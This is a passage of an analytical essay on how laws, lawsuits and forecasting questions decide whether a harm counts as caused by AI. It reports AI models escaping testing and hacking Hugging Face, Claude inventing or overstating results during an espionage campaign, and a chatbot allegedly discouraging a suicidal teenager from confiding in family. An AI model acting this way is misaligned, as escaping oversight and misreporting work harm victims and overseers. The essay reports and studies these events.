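The injury requirements are harder to defend. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that law, a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only as deception of the developer, subject to that category's limits. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked the state to strengthen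 it. New York's June 2025 bill would have been more likely to cover the incident. The National Law Review's summary of that version says that a model acting on its own without a user's request was reportable if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The missed tumour would not be reportable in either state. Even if the scan reader ran on a frontier model, a wrong reading is not a loss of control, and harm to one patient is far below the catastrophic threshold.

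### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation, to choose the targets, approve the move from one stage to the next and decide what data to take. They had also deceived the model about the purpose of the work.

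Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont objected that the report gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check their networks for the same intruder. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so outsiders could not test the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Others pointed out that hackers have automated parts of their work for decades, and that the group mostly used well-known tools. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, which people then had to check. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's reported speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

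In the Hugging Face hack, models broke into a real company's systems without a human attacker directing them. This makes a high degree of automation in the earlier campaign easier to believe, but evidence of how the work was divided in 2025 would have to come from Anthropic's logs or the victims' investigations.

Even if the 80 to 90 per cent figure is right, it is an answer to only one of three questions that people tended to conflate in the public debate.

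One measure is the share of steps the AI carried out, but that depends on what counts as a step. If a person decides to attack a particular ministry and the AI then runs a thousand automated probes, a percentage that gives the decision the same weight as each probe will overstate the AI's role.

AI is a but-for cause of an intrusion if the intrusion would not have happened without it. State-sponsored groups broke into companies and ministries long before language models existed, so this group could probably have attacked some of its thirty targets without AI. But it might not have had enough skilled people to attack all of them at once. In that case, AI could be a but-for cause of the intrusion at one company but not at another. To tell which intrusions depended on AI, investigators would need to know how the group was staffed and how fast it worked before it used AI.

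According to Anthropic, people chose the campaign's aim, which makes it misuse even if the model carried out nearly every step. An incident tracker would list the hackers if it recorded only primary causes, and would also list Claude if it counted contributing causes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would probably exclude the campaign, however much damage it did, because human approval of each stage looks like meaningful human supervision.

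### Deaths after chatbot conversations

In lawsuits that blame a chatbot for a suicide, the person who acts between the AI and the harm is also the victim. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward and allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Families with similar suits in other states also agreed to settle.

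Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him replies that made his death more likely. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

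In its answer, OpenAI called this "misuse", but Hoffmann limits that term to people who intend harm, which separates a fraudster from a teenager in distress who gets round a safeguard. In her scheme, a reply that encourages self-harm would be an AI failure. If the system behaved as its makers intended but was unsuitable for a lonely child, integration harm would fit better.

The argument for counting these deaths as caused by AI starts with how foreseeable they are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It would be hard for the company to call a vulnerable user unforeseeable. Unlike a search engine, which lists pages, a chatbot answers one person, remembers what they have said and can argue against their reasons for staying alive.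 If its replies strengthened a person's wish to die, the suicide was not independent of them, which weakens the case for treating it as an intervening act that breaks the chain of legal causation.

Earlier illness does not settle whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, because someone who was seriously ill might still have lived if the replies had been different. Those who would not count these suicides point first to illness, since many people who die by suicide have been ill for a long time and some would have died without ever opening the app. The person's own decision is a reason not to call the chatbot the primary cause, but a weaker reason to deny that it contributed.

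The most difficult objection is that many users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Users differ from the world population in age and country, so the true figure could be well above or below this. Some of these people will have confided in a chatbot shortly before they died, and some families will find the conversations. A death that follows a conversation is therefore weak evidence of causation. The content of the replies is stronger evidence, because coincidence can explain the timing of a conversation but not why the chatbot encouraged suicide.

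For a single death, the most useful evidence is the complete transcript, together with medical records from before the person began using the chatbot. Investigators could check whether the person's plans became more definite after particular replies, whether the person was about to tell someone but did not, and whether offers of help had any effect. Excerpts chosen by either side would not be enough, because the same conversation can contain a hundred referrals to a helpline and a handful of dangerous replies, and their order matters.

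As with automated cars, researchers can measure the overall effect on deaths only by making a comparison. When a company introduces a new safeguard to some users before others, they could compare suicide attempts and deaths in the two groups. If 1,000 users of one version died, against 900 in an otherwise similar group with a safer version, the first version probably caused about 100 additional deaths. But with only those figures, a family could show just a 10 per cent chance that their relative's death was one of the 100. That is far below the "more likely than not" standard in an injury claim, so the family would still need the transcript.

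## How the wording of forecasting questions changes the probabilities

Courts and regulators classify harm after it has happened. Forecasters have to guess in advance both what will happen and how somebody will classify it. Each question on a forecasting platform has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it settles as yes or no. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each kind of event is, and how likely the resolver (the person who settles the question) is to count it. If the scenarios exclude one another, the estimates combine like this:

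P(yes) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(counted | scenario)

Suppose a forecaster considers what might cause the first major AI disaster of the next ten years. She gives 2 per cent to a malfunction, 3 per cent to an operator's negligence, 6 per cent to misuse, 4 per cent to a war that AI made possible, and 85 per cent to no such disaster. The table uses these probabilities with four invented rules for which disasters count. The last rule counts a disaster only if a major newspaper blames the AI, so it also relies on her guess of how often one would.

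| Scenario | Probability | Malfunction only | Malfunction or negligence | Any AI involvement | A newspaper blames AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.8% (90% of cases) |
| Negligence | 3% | 0 | 3% | 3% | 1.5% (50%) |
| Misuse | 6% | 0 | 0 | 6% | 1.2% (20%) |
| War | 4% | 0 | 0 | 4% | 0.4% (10%) |
| **P(yes)** | | **2%** | **5%** | **15%** | **4.9%** |

Her beliefs are the same in every column, but her answer ranges from 2 to 15 per cent. The negligence rule and the newspaper rule give almost the same total, but a third of the newspaper rule's 4.9 per cent comes from misuse and war, which the negligence rule leaves out.

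### Which disasters count

Metaculus, a website that scores its users on the accuracy of their probabilities, has two questions about disasters set off by an AI malfunction before 2032. The AI must behave unexpectedly, and harm does not count if a human ordered it or caused it through negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. In November 2025 forecasters gave an 80 per cent probability to a malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That forecast is listed beside another Metaculus question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). Read strictly, the negligence rule would exclude an event like the Tempe crash, where the operator was watching television. The forecast therefore makes sense only if forecasters expect large malfunctions in which nobody was careless, or expect whoever resolves the question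 to apply the rule leniently.

On Manifold, people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. Its question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses a but-for test and also requires the incident to be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output. If a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, the event counts, although it would fail Metaculus's malfunction test. If the AI only helped with research, the event does not count. The question also excludes falls in share prices and incidents caused by simple narrow-purpose models, so losses from a basic scan reader missing tumours might not count, even if it missed many.

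The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini instead based his 2024 question on fault. The question, which Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* copies, is about the deaths and damage that AI will cause within a three-day period. The AI must be the primary cause, and Carlini suggests thinking of the primary cause as whoever is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that no human reviews, a collapse counts, but if an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes reviews the design and signs it off, the collapse is the engineer's fault. The doctor in the scan example is in the engineer's position, so the missed tumour would not count. Under this rule, a company could keep the same collapse out of the count by having a hurried engineer approve each design.

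Other Manifold markets are strict in other ways. *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* excludes any accident in which AI was "only a contributing factor". *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* requires the AI to have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement, and following an authorised person's orders does not qualify. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risks and ignored them, so internal warnings before a disaster would make it less likely to count.

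The description of Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which an AI wrote, excludes misuse and any harmful system that was operating as designed. It names the AI Incident Database as a source for resolution, but that database also lists misuse and unproven allegations, so an entry there could not settle the question.

Questions about the largest catastrophes tend to have broader rules. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode". It defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10 per cent in the human population within five years. The criteria cover catastrophes "resulting principally from" the deployment of AI, so a war fought with AI weapons that worked perfectly might qualify, despite the word "failure-mode" in the title. In March 2025 the 384 forecasters had a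 median of 30 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10 to 66.6 per cent. These forecasts assume that a catastrophe happens. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of one this century at 33 per cent in early 2025, and multiplying the two figures gives about a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a catastrophe counted as caused by AI if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. This is a but-for test with a time limit, and it covers catastrophes that involve negligence, misuse or war. But if terrorists used AI to design a virus and stored it for two years before releasing it, the resulting catastrophe might not count.

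Metaculus' question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the same test. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute's own report on this work, summarises the requirement as AI being "a proximate cause". A lawyer would take that phrase to mean that the harm must also be foreseeable, which the one-year limit does not require. A forecaster who read only the summary could reasonably have left out a catastrophe that nobody foresaw.

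Manifold's question *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires a finding, in an official report or reported by a major news organisation, that the use or misuse of AI was a primary cause of the deaths. A disaster that investigators never explained would not count, even if AI caused it.

The table gives the most recent dated figures for several of these questions.

| Question | Rule on AI's role | Probability | Date | Participants |
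|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 (dschwarz and will_aldred' page) | Malfunction without human negligence | 80% | November 2025 | 141 |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 (same page) | Same | 40% | November 2025 | 41 |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion by the end of 2030 (Manifold) | But-for cause, with AI more than a tool | 71% | July 2025 | 70 |
| 1,000 deaths or $1 billion within three days, by 2027 (Manifold) | AI at fault | 15% | December 2025 | 3 |
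| 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 (Manifold) | Official or press finding of primary cause | 73% | February 2026 | 6 |
| Over $100 million in damage in 2026 (Manifold) | Loss of control, not misuse | 25% | May 2026 | 26 |

The size of the disaster, the deadline and the forecasters change from row to row, so these differences do not measure the effect of wording. The markets with three and six traders are also almost useless as evidence, since one person's bet can set the price. In one thinly traded Manifold series in early 2025, the probability of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people was 56 per cent, and the probability of one killing at least 1,000 was 55 per cent. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

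### When the resolver has to choose

Traders can predict an event correctly and still lose because of how the question is worded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power". The criteria included being prevented from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally, might have covered being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Questions about AI are more open to this problem because people disagree about the cause even when they agree on the facts.

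On the "blamed" market, a trader asked whether a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if it was safer than human drivers but still killed 1,000 people over the years. The creator replied in December 2025 that it would. The market therefore resolves on total deaths caused, without subtracting lives saved. The original rules required one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents", so the reply changed the bet for people who had bet on a single disaster.

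In Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths*, traders bet on which company would be most to blame if AI killed at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. The creator, Nuño Sempere, excluded deaths from health insurers' use of AI to deny care, partly because they were not a discrete enough event, but agreed that studies showing thousands of extra suicides as a result of AI would be enough. Deaths accumulate slowly in both cases, so it is hard to see what separates them. A trader also asked about somebody causing a meltdown by replacing a nuclear reactor's control program with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sempere thought Anthropic would probably not be responsible unless Claude had suggested the idea. That distinction is sensible, but traders could not have inferred it from the word "responsible".

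Forecasters have raised the same doubts. On a Manifold market about AI killing half a billion people before 2030, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the most likely route was a person using AI to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?" A trader on Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors would count as "agentic", or whether an AI had to blow up an office building.

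In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that various causes would each kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. Six members answered for AI, with estimates from 1 to 40 per cent and an aggregate of about 10 per cent. One wrote that they were "not sure whether AI-caused wars count there", while another assumed that they did. The second forecaster put the chance of superintelligence arriving within the decade at 40 per cent, and the chance of a million deaths at 70 per cent if it arrived and 20 per cent if it did not. Together these give 40 per cent, the highest of the six estimates.

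Samotsvety combined the answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which partly hides this disagreement. If leaving out wars had halved the 40 per cent answer, the group's figure would have dropped only from 9.7 to 8.4 per cent. The drop would have been larger if several members had made the same assumption, but not all of them said what they had assumed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a similar division among the experts it surveyed in May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. For them, P(counted | scenario) is close to 1 for almost any future war or pandemic. Experts who gave lower shares treated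 the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore agree on the chance of a nuclear war but disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe.

Metaculus administrators resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if it is unclear what happened, for example because news reports conflict. This would fit a blackout if investigators could not tell whether an AI system had caused it. Administrators annul a question if the facts are clear but the question is not, or if one of its assumptions has failed. They would have reason to annul the blackout question if investigators knew exactly what the system had done but the criteria gave no way to classify it. Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open, after considering whether this is fair to people who have already answered. For some especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council,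 a named person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

Ambiguous and annulled questions do not affect anyone's score, so forecasters can ignore those outcomes. Suppose the invented rule counts malfunction and negligence, and the administrators would annul the question after misuse. The forecaster should then divide her 5 per cent probability by the 94 per cent of cases that receive a score, to get 5.3 per cent. If the chance of annulment were 50 per cent, the same 5 per cent would become 10 per cent.

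In one question, dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether people would widely attribute a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had the same deadline but a looser test, under which the attack only had to use language models "in some important way". Both resolved no, as nearly all forecasters had expected, so they are weak tests of the causal wording. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 came too late for either. Had it happened in time, the resolver of the Metaculus question could easily have called AI's role important, but would have had more trouble deciding whether the attack was "major".

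### What the surveys show about wording

Surveys can test the effect of wording directly by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The research organisation AI Impacts ran the survey in autumn 2023.

One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent. A separate group of 661 estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. A third version limited the first question to the next 100 years, and its median was also 5 per cent.

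Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more probable cause. Yet the median forecast was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for advances in AI. Perhaps people find a specific mechanism easier to imagine than "advances". Many people also answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. Causal wording can therefore affect a forecast by changing which events count and which events people think of.

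The format of the answer can change a forecast even when the event stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take until there was a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task. They asked others how likely this was within fixed numbers of years. The combined answers reached 50 per cent at 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second.

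The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public about extinction risk. People who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median estimate of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples changed along with the format, so either could explain the difference, and neither involves the definition of an AI-caused event.

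Researchers sometimes confuse the question they asked with a different one. In an earlier survey of its AI panel, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the world best matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers pointed out that the figure was a predicted share of panellists, not a probability.

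AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, but they were still unpublished in March 2026. The delay complicated Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a market on whether the median in the "next" survey would exceed 5 per cent. Some traders, including automated ones, bet that it would not because the 2023 survey had found exactly 5 per cent. The creator then ruled that "next" meant the 2024 survey, because the market opened that year, and extended the deadline.

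### Different forecasters, same definition

Wording cannot explain most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. In the XPT, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions) used the same definitions. The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 was 12 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

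*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical group. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it left out futures in which AI took power but the economy grew and many humans survived. The organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60 per cent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The medians rose to 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent in the sceptical group.

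Survey results also depend on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 AI researchers, and their median fell between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. They also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had advanced considerably.

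Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The experts' answers about larger disasters depended on how fast they assumed AI would improve. They put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress.

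Probabilities on different platforms can also differ because forecasters have different incentives. A trader who correctly bets on human extinction can't collect the winnings. In early 2025, the probability of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 was 5 per cent on one Manifold market and 13 per cent on another. The second market was due to cancel its bets in 2027, before anyone could know the answer, so someone betting on extinction could profit by selling at a higher price before then. The two markets may also have attracted different traders.

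To isolate the effect of causal wording, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to versions of a question that have the same disaster size, deadline and answer format and differ only in the causal rule. A simpler improvement would be to ask each forecaster for separate probabilities of disasters from malfunction, negligence, misuse and AI-enabled war. Readers could then decide for themselves which of these count as caused by AI.
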